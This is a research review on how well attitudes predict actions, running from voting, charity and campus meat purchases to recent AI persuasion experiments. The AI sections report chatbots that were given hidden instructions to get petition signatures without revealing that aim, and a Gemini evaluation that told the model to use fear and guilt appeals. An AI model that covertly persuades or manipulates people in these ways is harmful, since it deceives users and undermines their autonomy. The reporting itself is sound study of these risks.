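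Turnout records show whether someone voted but not which candidate they chose. The secret ballot protects voters from bribery and threats by making it impossible to connect a ballot with a name, which also prevents researchers from checking how someone voted. Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, confirmed turnout in official records but had to ask people which candidate they had chosen. Asking people how they voted is an especially weak way to detect change. The 2025 small-area paper cites panel surveys from Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany in which people who had switched parties misreported their earlier vote much more often than others did.

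Researchers can instead use official results for small areas, but these give only totals for each area. Suppose 30% of a precinct's voters discussed cages with a chatbot and 40% of the precinct's voters supported a ban. Anywhere from none to all of those who had the discussion could have voted for the ban. Randomly assigning whole precincts solves this problem but dilutes the effect. If 5% of voters in the chosen precincts take part and become ten percentage points more likely to support a ban, the overall result in those precincts moves by only half a point. Smaller areas allow finer comparisons but threaten ballot secrecy. If everyone in a tiny precinct votes the same way, anyone with the published result and the list of who voted can work out each person's choice.

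Election results can also change a lot while few people change their minds. Hartig and colleagues found that 79% of Joe Biden's 2020 voters voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 15% did not vote and 6% chose someone else. Among Donald Trump's 2020 voters, 85% supported him again, 11% did not vote and 4% chose someone else. Both parties lost more of these voters to abstention than to other candidates.

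Social pressure can affect who votes. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some Michigan households a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated list after the next election. Turnout was 37.8% in those households and 29.7% in the control group, although the letter gave people no new reason to prefer any candidate.

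### When surveys predict votes well

The best evidence for trusting what people say comes from a Swiss study. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, and voters received a short description of each applicant beforehand. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto asked survey respondents to judge invented applicants who varied in the same ways, such as in country of origin and education. They then compared each characteristic's effect in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

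The most accurate question format asked respondents to judge two applicants side by side. Its estimated effects were within two percentage points of the real ones on average.

This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's argument, since the survey reproduced the decision almost exactly, including the information voters had. The decision also suited a survey because voting takes little effort and no daily habit interferes with it. The researchers compared differences between applicants rather than overall levels of support, so a general tendency to sound more welcoming in surveys would largely cancel out, as fixed biases do between the arms of an experiment. Answers to questions that present trade-offs can therefore be good evidence of what people weigh in a decision, even if they overstate how often people will act.

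### Giving: what people would pay and what they do pay

When asked how much they would give, people name larger sums if they don't have to pay, a tendency called hypothetical bias. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies and found that the median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few studies had very high ratios. Both reviews cover many kinds of goods, so neither gives an exact correction for gifts to charity.

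Subtracting one arm's average from the other's removes a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but not one that multiplies answers. If people would really give $2.00 in the control arm and $2.40 in the treatment arm, but everyone triples the amount when the question is hypothetical, the averages are $6.00 and $7.20, and the apparent effect is $1.20 instead of $0.40. The proportional increase is still 20%, but it would also be wrong if the conversation changed how much people exaggerate.

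Economists avoid hypothetical bias with incentive-compatible choices, in which people do best by stating their true preferences. A standard method dates from a 1964 paper by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. Suppose a box of free-range eggs is worth $5 to Dana. She states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the price is at or below her figure, she buys the eggs at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

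Suppose an item is worth $5 to Dana. If she says $7 and the price turns out to be $6, she overpays by $1. If she says $3 and the price is $4, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. Her figure determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so no other figure can leave her better off than $5 would.

Researchers can study giving in the same way. They offer Dana a series of choices between money for herself and a $10 donation to an animal charity, then carry out one of her choices at random. If she takes the donation over $3 but not over $4, the donation is worth between $3 and $4 to her. This measures what she values more closely than a rating does, because she has to weigh the charity's work against other uses for the money.

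The incentive to be accurate is often weak, however. In the egg example, if all prices from $0 to $10 are equally likely, misstating a true value v as b costs on average

(b − v)² / 20

Saying $7 instead of $5 therefore costs Dana an average of 20 cents, or 2 cents if the researchers carry out the choices of only one participant in ten. Someone who wants to look generous or please the researchers (as people do in real-money tasks too) may be willing to pay that. Dana may also misunderstand the rules or doubt that the charity will get the money.

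A charity's own records avoid some of these problems, because donors use their own money and may not know that anyone is studying them. The records show when and how much people gave, but not their gifts to other charities or the hours they volunteered. Dana may have changed her priorities if her gift for hens replaces one to a food bank, but not if she simply made her usual December gift to the same charity on a different date. To distinguish these cases, researchers need records from before and after the gift, ideally from more than one charity.

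The size of a gift also depends on income and on who is asking. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier, 2012) reports a door-to-door fundraising experiment in which some households received a flyer the day before, with a box to tick if they did not want a visit. The flyer reduced giving by 28 to 42%, so some of the lost gifts would probably have been made to avoid an awkward refusal.

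### Buying: a class on the ethics of meat

Purchases are attractive evidence because people make many of them and shops already record them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, used such records to test whether philosophy teaching changes what students eat. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

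The study analysed 1,143 students in four large courses at a Californian university. In about half the discussion groups, students read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, debated it for 50 minutes and could watch a video. The other groups did the same with an argument for giving to charity. In the spring, the university's enrolment system assigned many students to matched groups almost at random, but the researchers could not arrange this in the autumn.

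About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.35 SD. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The drop relative to the charity group was roughly 0.15 SD.

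Students did not know that anyone would look at their purchases, so the drop is unlikely to have come from a wish to please the researchers. Demand effects were more likely to affect the questionnaire, although the charity group did not simply repeat the argument they had read against spending on luxuries. They were *less* likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending.

Students' answers were only weakly related to what they bought. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at −0.13 with the share of purchases containing meat, and even a stated plan to choose other food correlated at only −0.22. This may be partly because the records contained few meals per student after the class, which makes each student's share imprecise. The class changed both average opinion and average purchases, but there is no clear evidence that the same students changed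 both. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have already thought meat was wrong before the class and planned to eat less of it only after it.

A second behavioural measure showed no difference between the groups. Students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group, 10% of those who used one bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. This is consistent with the purchase records. If the class had reduced the odds of choosing meat by as much as it did in those records, the share of voucher meals with meat would have fallen from 90% to about 88%. The 373 vouchers used were too few to detect that difference.

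In the follow-up study *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) gave all 730 students in the analysis the lesson on meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% among those who answered both questionnaires. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, but stayed at about 30% among students outside the courses. The result supports the first study, but the purchase records covered only 113 of the students who took the lesson, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the comparison group.

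At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 1 in 19 in one group to 11 in 14 in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and said they intended to pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. A pledge signed among classmates may reflect their influence as much as the student's own values.

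### How typical is the meat class?

Most attempts to get people to eat less meat have had very little effect. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) pooled results for 112 treatments from 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants, all of which measured consumption at least a day after treatment began. The treatments reduced consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (SD), or 0.01 SD after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Appeals to animal welfare reduced it by an average of 0.03 SD.

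When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed their criteria, the average rose to 0.20 SD, which suggests that weaker designs exaggerate success. Criticism of their methods also makes the exact average uncertain. Jané (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the open data and code but objects to extensive guesswork in coding effect sizes, the exclusion of small studies and the lack of a serious assessment of bias.

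The effect of the philosophy class was about twice this average, but both findings can be right. Green and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of true effects exceed 0.1 SD, and fifty minutes of discussion with classmates is a stronger treatment than most leaflets. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a randomised test of an animal-advocacy pamphlet that used data on more than 200,000 food purchases at a college, found no lasting effect on students as a whole. Both studies of the philosophy class come from the same team and university, so they are weak evidence that the result would hold elsewhere.

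Habit helps to explain why diets are hard to change. Conner and Norman report that changing attitudes has less effect on frequent behaviours, such as eating, than on occasional ones, such as going for cancer screening. Price and supply matter too. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* describes a college study in which the dining service always offered plant-based meals at the same price as meat, so students who wanted to change could do so easily. Someone shopping on a budget in a small town might hold the same values as those students but buy different food.

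In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat cut down more than a control group during the month. Three months later the groups no longer differed, but only because the control group had also cut down. Without a control group, the pledge would have seemed to have a lasting effect.

Purchase records miss food that people buy elsewhere, and they don't show who eats it. Researchers can also misjudge a treatment's effect if they count only some kinds of meat. In Green and colleagues' analysis, treatments aimed only at red and processed meat reduced consumption of it by 0.25 SD, but participants may have replaced beef with chicken. That switch would probably be good for the climate and bad for animals, since it takes many more chickens than cattle to produce the same amount of meat. A researcher who counted only red meat could wrongly conclude that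 the treatment had reduced animal suffering.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks measures by how closely they reflect a value, starting with the closest. An act ranks higher if it makes people give up something else they care about, recurs across situations and depends little on habit, access or who else is present. The order is a judgement and would change with the study's design. For example, signing a petition that could get someone fired would rank far above signing the ordinary petitions that some AI experiments count.

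| Measure | Cost to the participant | Visibility to the researcher | Closeness to a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated real-money choices between competing goals | Low to moderate | Full, and participants know it | High, if they understand the options |
| Gifts from one's own money | Moderate to high | Low, unless charities share records | Fairly high, but income and social pressure matter |
| Purchases over several months | Moderate, and it adds up | Partial, usually one shop or card | Fairly high, but habit, price and supply matter |
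| Secret vote on one issue | Low, mainly time | None for individuals, only area totals | Medium |
| One gift from a study bonus | Low | Full, and participants know it | Medium |
| Petition signature or short pledge | Very low | Full if the researcher collects it | Fairly low |
| Turnout | Low, mainly time | High where records are public | Low, because it doesn't reveal the choice |
| Hypothetical payment or stated intention | None | Full for the answer, none for the act | Low |

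## AI experiments that measured both attitudes and actions

Several recent AI experiments recorded whether people signed petitions or gave away money from a study bonus, though these actions are fairly weak evidence of what people value. Some also measured the same people's attitudes, so they can show whether an AI affects stated views and actions in the same way.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, that collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants rated their support for one of eight real petitions, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. One petition, run by Compassion in World Farming, called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. Participants then chatted with an AI for about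 seven minutes. In the treatment arms, the AI had hidden instructions to persuade participants to sign the petition without revealing that aim. In the control arm, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics.

Afterwards, participants rated their support again and could sign the petition on a separate web page. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

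In September, participants could also give the organisation part of their own bonus of £0.50 to £4, or click a button up to 100 times to raise 3p per click. They could move the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In March, they decided whether 25p of the researchers' money went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

| Effect of a persuasive conversation | September 2025 | March 2026 |
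|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's organisation over an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Gave from their own bonus | +£0.08 | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | +2.3 | not measured |
| Support for the petition | +0.07 to +0.20 SD, depending on the AI's instructions | +0.15 SD |

The effects were smaller where helping took money or effort. The extra clicks raised about 7p per person, and the effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

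Signing rose more than expected from the change in attitudes. A yes-or-no outcome has an SD of at most 50 percentage points, so the March rise of 19.7 points is at least 0.39 SD. In the earlier reviews of behaviour change, behaviour changed 0.27 to 0.81 times as much as attitudes. At those ratios, a rise of 0.15 SD in support should have raised signing by at most about 6 points. The comparison is rough, because those reviews covered behaviours that are harder than filling in a form straight after a conversation. But it suggests that most of the new signatures came from people who had not changed their minds about the petition.

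### Does changing more minds produce more signatures?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conversations that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The September experiment had 15 treatment conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of instructions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. The March experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation across them was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes "may generalize poorly to behaviour".

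However, 15 conditions are too few to show that a correlation is absent. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r, measured across n conditions, into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the September experiment, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which corresponds to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. For the eight strategies in March, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79. If both experiments estimate the same correlation, combining them narrows the interval to between −0.37 and 0.51.

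These results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Even if an experiment measured every effect perfectly, it would need about 29 conditions for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 15 conditions from September as independent even though those conditions share models and instructions.

Random error in the estimates also weakens correlations. Each September condition had roughly 430 people, so chance would move its signing rate by about 2 percentage points. If the true effects on signing also varied between conditions with an SD of 2 points, half the variance in the estimates would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42 on average.

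Noise was probably a smaller problem in March, when each strategy had about 1,000 people. The paper's test for differences between the strategies suggests that about two thirds of the variation in their signing effects was real. But the strategies were all meant to get a signature, and their effects were similar, from +16.2 to +23.7 percentage points. A correlation across strategies is hard to detect when they differ this little. It also leaves out the most obvious difference, between a conversation that argues for a petition and one about recycling. The persuasive conversations raised both average support and signing, so a study that measures only attitudes may still be a fair guide to whether an AI affects behaviour at all, even if it can't show which of several persuasive AIs affects it most.

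Comparing what the AI told people gives better evidence that attitudes and actions can change separately. In September, an AI instructed to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for an AI given one of 200 randomly generated persuasion instructions, but signing rose by similar amounts, about 12 and 13 points respectively. In March, the strategy based on facts was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures (+16.2 points, against an average of about 20 for the others). The researchers assigned people to these instructions at random and had planned the March comparison in advance, so this evidence does not depend on a correlation across a handful of points. Facts about the issue had no advantage over other approaches in getting people to act, though conversations full of facts still produced many more signatures than conversations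 about recycling.

The other finding is that some strategies changed attitudes very little. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD, and some were not statistically significant, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. An AI can therefore gain many signatures while barely changing average support for the cause.

Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit the same pattern. In September, the conditions in which people said they learned more also tended to have larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87), but not on signing (−0.15). The 95% intervals for the two correlations do not overlap. This difference may be partly because learning and support were both measured by questionnaire, and agreeable respondents can give high ratings on both.

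None of these comparisons shows directly whether the people who changed their minds were the people who signed. Suppose researchers try two versions of Dana's conversation about hens on 100 people each. In version A, 20 people turn against cages, and the same 20 sign. In version B, 10 people turn against cages and sign, and so do 10 others who opposed cages all along. Version A changed twice as many minds, but both versions produced 20 signatures. The averages therefore show no link between attitudes and action, even though everyone who changed their mind signed. Conversely, conditions that change more minds may also produce more signatures even if the people who sign are not the ones who changed their minds.

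### Who changed their minds and who signed

Hackenburg and colleagues separated prior supporters, who had rated their agreement with the petition above 5 out of 7, from everyone else. The conversations changed behaviour mainly among prior supporters, but changed attitudes mainly among the others. This difference matters more for judging value change than the lack of a correlation does, because it suggests that many of the new signatures reflect views people held before they talked to the AI.

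The analysis was exploratory (the researchers had not committed to it in advance), so it needs repeating. Prior supporters may also differ from others in ways that matter, such as how often they sign petitions. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters had little room left on the scale to report a rise, and concluded that it did not.

A single process could explain why sceptics changed their minds without signing the petition, if people sign only when their support is above some threshold. If the threshold is 5.5, a conversation that moves someone from 2 to 4 changes their attitude a great deal but produces no signature, while a small increase is enough to make someone at 5.4 sign. This does not explain why supporters signed without becoming more supportive. Something else must have changed for them, such as having the petition in front of them or a reason to act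 at once.

If the pattern is real, a larger effect on behaviour can go with a *smaller* change in what people think. Suppose Dana's conversation gets an extra 25% of prior supporters and an extra 5% of other people to sign. It raises concern for hens by 0.1 points among supporters and 0.6 points among the others. The results then depend on who takes part:

| Prior supporters in the sample | Rise in signing | Rise in average concern |
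|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 percentage points | 0.45 points |
| 70% | 19 percentage points | 0.25 points |

Signatures alone would suggest that the AI had changed the second group more, although it changed their concern only about half as much. A designer checking whether an AI is shifting its principals' values could make the same mistake. The AI might prompt activism among people whose values are unchanged, or slowly persuade sceptics who never sign anything. Even the attitude scores cover only one petition and the organisation behind it, so they can't show whether anyone gave the cause more weight relative to their other goals.

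Demand could also have produced some of the signatures. Participants in the treatment arms had just heard an AI ask them to sign when the researchers' survey gave them the opportunity. The control group had the same opportunity but a much weaker hint about what the researchers hoped to see. If the treated participants responded to their stronger hint no more than people in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments responded to the weak wording, demand could explain up to 0.26 SD, which is less than the March effect. If they responded as much as people did to the strong wording, demand could explain the whole effect.

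Having to give a campaign a real name and email address probably discouraged some people from signing just to be helpful. But many participants in the March experiment may have known what the study was about. Between them, the two experiments had 3,171 more responses than people, so if nobody took part twice in the same experiment, about a third of the March participants had also been in the September one, which ended with a debriefing.

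Some of the AI's strategies created an obligation to sign. One led participants from shared values to stated intentions and then to explicit pledges, and raised signing by 20.6 points. Another had them plan when, where and how they would act, and raised signing by 21.2 points. Someone who has just promised to sign may do so to keep their word. Conversations with an AI could have this effect outside a study too, but it doesn't require any change in values.

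### Raising money for Save the Children

A signature costs no money, so donations are a harder test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

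The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text conversation with a canvasser, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or with a control AI that discussed a neutral subject. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% interval |
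|---|---|---|---|
| AI asking for donations | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI on a neutral subject | 341 | – | – |

The AI raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers did. It persuaded more people to give (6 percentage points more), and those who gave donated about 13p more on average.

Demand effects are less likely to explain the difference between the AI and the canvassers than the difference between the AI and the control group. Both the AI and the canvassers asked for money for the same charity, so participants in either group could easily guess what the study was about, and any extra generosity that came from guessing should largely cancel out. Demand effects could still explain some of the difference, because the AI may have made the request more forcefully. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all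 seven persuasion methods they were asked about, including getting them to make commitments and to plan their donation.

The 21.3p has no such protection, because nobody asked the control group for a donation. De Quidt and colleagues' giving task showed that people will give up small sums of real money to please a researcher.

The donations may also reflect changed beliefs. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual gifts achieve. A person who learns that £1 does more good than they had thought has a reason to give more, even if they care about children no more than before. These facts concern what the donation itself will accomplish, unlike the facts about political issues that gave no advantage in the petition experiments.

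The paper's results on attitudes come from separate conversations about UK policies. In one of those experiments, canvassers raised agreement with a policy by 6.9 points out of 100, and AI models raised it by 5.9 points more. The AI's advantage appeared in both attitudes and donations, but no participant had both a before-and-after attitude measure and a donation to compare. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that persuasive effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers want to hear. This supports their attitude results more than their donation result, because when they gave returning participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on giving.

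Researchers can reduce demand effects further by having participants choose among requests for the same thing. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six social media posts from six charities, without revealing which were written by people and which by an AI. Participants rated how persuasive each post was and divided a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves. In two experiments with about 650 people each, the AI's posts received higher ratings and slightly more money. A wish to seem generous could have increased total giving, but it gave participants no reason to favour the AI's posts. However, the design provides little evidence about values. In the first experiment, all six charities funded cancer research, so participants could move a few cents from one to another without ranking one goal above another.

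### When views moved more than actions

In the petition experiments, some strategies changed behaviour while hardly changing attitudes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found something closer to the reverse in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either talked with the AI, which argued for one side, or turned over information cards that favoured one side.

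Two versions of the AI had the same hidden goal, but only one was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. After stating their final view, participants could take two kinds of action. In the policy experiments, they could say they were willing to sign an anonymous petition and could donate part of a $3 bonus (or a local equivalent). In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a small bonus. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

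The table compares the cards with the AI that had instructions to manipulate. The figures for strengthened views cover people who began neutral or on the side that the AI or the cards favoured, and the figures for switching cover people who began on the other side. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

| | Strengthened their view | Switched sides | Petition or adviser | Gave or staked money |
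|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: AI | 56% | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| Policy: cards | 47% | 31% | 34% | 12% |
| Finance: AI | 49% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| Finance: cards | 17% | 35% | 17% | 52% |
| Health: AI | 59% | 55% | 21% | 11% |
| Health: cards | 58% | 46% | 20% | 10% |

The AI got more people to switch sides in all three areas, but its effects on actions were smaller and less consistent. In the policy experiments, there was a statistically significant difference in petition signing but not in donations. In finance, the AI increased investment but not requests for advice. In health, neither action changed significantly.

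Instructing the AI to manipulate people made little difference to what they did. In the policy conversations, 30% of the AI's messages contained a manipulative technique when it had those instructions, compared with 9% when it had only the goal. Yet 40% of participants in the first group and 39% in the second were willing to sign, and 15% donated in each group.

The results may differ from those of the petition experiments partly because Akbulut and colleagues told the AI to change people's views, while the AI in the petition experiments was told to get a signature. The comparison groups also differed. People who read one-sided cards had already received some persuasion, so the differences in the table understate the AI's effect compared with no persuasion. Neither study shows that AI generally affects attitudes more than behaviour, or the reverse.

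The policy actions are also hard to interpret because participants saw only a petition that matched their final view. If the totals include signatures for either side, a person who rejected the AI's case and signed against it counts as having acted. If they include only signatures for the AI's side, the total rises automatically when people switch to that side. Suppose 40% of people sign whichever petition they see, and the AI raises the share who end up on its side from 60% to 75%. Signatures for its side rise from 24% to 30% of participants, although nobody has become more willing to sign.

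Comparing the AI with cards partly controls for demand effects, since both groups received a one-sided case and could guess which way it was meant to push them. The financial task may be an exception. The researchers told participants that they were testing an AI investment platform, so people who had spent several minutes talking with the platform's AI may have felt more strongly than card readers that a good tester would invest. They may also have invested because they were more confident about the returns, which is a belief and not a value.

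The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants thought that real money was at stake. Any participants who suspected otherwise had less reason to treat a donation as a sacrifice. In some settings, people's general readiness to agree may have mattered more than any change of mind. Indian participants were more willing than British or American participants to take the actions in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer strengthened their views. These figures combine the AI and card groups, so they show differences between the samples, not the AI's effect on each.

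### Green choices without a purchase

Buying different products would be better evidence of changed priorities than signing a petition, particularly if people kept buying them. But researchers sometimes use "behaviour" for choices that have no consequences. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke about sustainability with a different animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of Greta Thunberg, a likeness of Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

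Before and after the intervention, participants chose between two products in each of four pairs, such as two shampoos at the same price, one with less packaging. They did not buy or receive the products, and the researchers did not observe their ordinary shopping. Participants also reported their past use of plastic, water and energy, and said how much of a study bonus they would pledge to a climate cause.

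People who spoke with a character chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had almost no effect. Only the whale produced a statistically significant rise in environmental attitudes, of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The unnamed woman increased low-packaging choices by 0.40 but attitudes by only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. None of the conversations detectably changed how much people would pledge or their willingness to share climate information.

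Participants who had no conversation with an AI still chose an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time. They may have inferred from the repeated task and the questions about the environment which answers the study favoured (a demand effect), or they may simply have started to notice packaging. Talking with a character added a further increase of about the same size.

Subtracting the control group's rise removes this shared influence, but not the effect of any further hint in the conversation. The AI could bring up the packaging footprint of refills, and participants then chose between products that differed in packaging. A participant who wanted to do what seemed expected could do so without giving anything up, because the prices were the same and no product would arrive.

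The text chatbot's failure counts against the simplest version of this explanation. It had the same facts and discussed the same subject, so its users should have been about as able to guess the study's purpose. Demand effects alone could explain the results only if a face and a voice made people more eager to please. That is possible, but it is equally possible that the characters held people's attention better or made the argument more vivid.

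The choices therefore show that the characters affected how people made a free choice on a screen. They don't show whether anyone would pay more or use a less convenient shop to get less packaging. Schwitzgebel and colleagues' records of campus meals are stronger evidence on this point, because the students were spending money on food they would eat and did not know that researchers would see their purchases. An AI experiment could use the same method by getting participants' consent to share shop records for a broad study of spending, then running the conversation as a separate study some weeks later.

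## Follow-up surveys and ordinary use

Most experiments on AI persuasion record people's answers and actions within minutes of the conversation. If researchers ask again weeks later and still find a difference between the groups, some explanations of the first result become much less likely.

### What a delay can rule out

Suppose researchers ask Dana about hens again four weeks after her conversation. A passing shift of attention should have faded by then, as the shift in priorities after discussing a dilemma with a chatbot did by the next task. Dana's wish to please should also be weaker, since she hasn't just spent ten minutes hearing which view the chatbot promotes. But it may return if the invitation mentions a study of AI and animal welfare, because she can guess that the researchers hope to find a lasting change.

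A changed belief can survive any delay. Dana may still know a month later how little room a caged hen has.

She may also want to be consistent. If she said 5 the first time to be helpful, she may remember that answer and repeat it, or take it as a sign of what she thinks. Comparing the arms doesn't remove this effect, because the conversation raised first answers only in the treatment arm. Researchers could test for it by asking only a random half of each arm the question right after the conversation. If the delayed effect is just as large among people who weren't asked then, consistency with a first answer can't be the cause.

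A delayed effect can put a lower limit on how much of the immediate effect was genuine. Suppose the conversation raises average concern by 0.4 points immediately and by 0.15 points a month later. If genuine effects only fade, and nothing else lasts a month, at least 0.15 of the 0.4 points was genuine. The other 0.25 might have been demand, passing attention or a real change that wore off as people forgot the arguments or heard opposing ones, so a follow-up that finds no effect doesn't show that the first answers were insincere.

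### Hiding the link between two surveys

An obfuscated follow-up is a later survey that researchers disguise so that participants do not connect it with the experiment. The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth have used them to study support for immigration and for policies that help Black Americans. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, followed their recommendations in an experiment on American support for Ukraine.

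1. Wait long enough for the first survey to fade from memory. Participants completed Walter's follow-up after 29 days on average.
2. Invite the same people from an account with a different researcher name.
3. Change the survey's appearance. Walter used a new header, layout and colour scheme.
4. Add filler questions on other subjects, so that the survey looks unrelated to the experiment.
5. Ask the original question again on the same scale, so that the two sets of answers are comparable.
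6. Compare people according to the arms to which the researchers first assigned them.

Participants are most likely to see through the disguise at the fifth step, because they may recognise the question. Researchers could reduce this risk by rewording it, but that would make it harder to tell how much of the original effect was left. They could also ask participants at the end whether the survey reminded them of another one.

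In the experiment, which ran in December 2024, 811 Americans rated what the next administration should do about aid to Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). People who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level, could not take part. Participants then had up to six minutes to talk with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the treatment group, the chatbot argued for the midpoint, whichever side the participant started on. Everyone then briefly described a favourite holiday and answered the question about aid again.

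The treatment group's average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more than the control group's, or about 0.42 SD. In the treatment group, 33% moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. Most people in each group did not move.

The control group makes this effect harder to interpret. Its chatbot also discussed Ukraine, but Walter instructed it to validate participants' existing views and make participants more confident in them. Some people might have moderated their views after an impartial discussion, and this chatbot may have prevented that. The difference between the groups would then be larger than the persuasive chatbot's own effect.

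Demand effects are also a plausible explanation of the immediate result, because the persuasive chatbot was instructed to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best. Walter replies that 0.42 SD is more than three times the typical demand effect of 0.13 SD. But the 0.13 figure comes from the weak wording in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, and the strong wording produced 0.6 SD. Walter also replies that participants could see either changing their minds or resisting persuasion as admirable. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which response they thought the researcher wanted.

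The follow-up is better evidence. About 70% of the original participants took part, and those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were still significantly closer to the midpoint than the control group. A wish to please in the moment can't explain this difference unless many of them saw through the follow-up's disguise. The difference could still reflect lasting beliefs rather than changed values, since the treatment group also reported learning more new information from the chatbot.

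### Clicks, messages and a dollar to share

Walter also looked for changes in behaviour. At the end of the first survey, participants could copy a ready-made message to their representative in Congress, asking for more aid to Ukraine, less aid, or moderate aid that avoided escalation. They could also follow a link to the representative's contact page or to a newspaper article about the war. Walter could see whether they copied a message or clicked a link, but not whether they sent anything.

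Few people chose the moderate message or opened the article. The treatment group did each somewhat more often than the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant. With roughly 400 people in each group, if 3% of the control group took an action, about 7% of the treatment group would have to take it for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is therefore compatible with either no effect or a doubling of the rate.

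The other behavioural measure comes from a second experiment, in August 2025, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. Participants talked with an AI, talked with another participant whom Walter paid to persuade them, or read a list of arguments. They then played a dictator game, deciding how much of a $1 bonus to give someone on the opposite side of the issue. The average gift was between 20 and 25 cents in every group, with no significant differences between groups.

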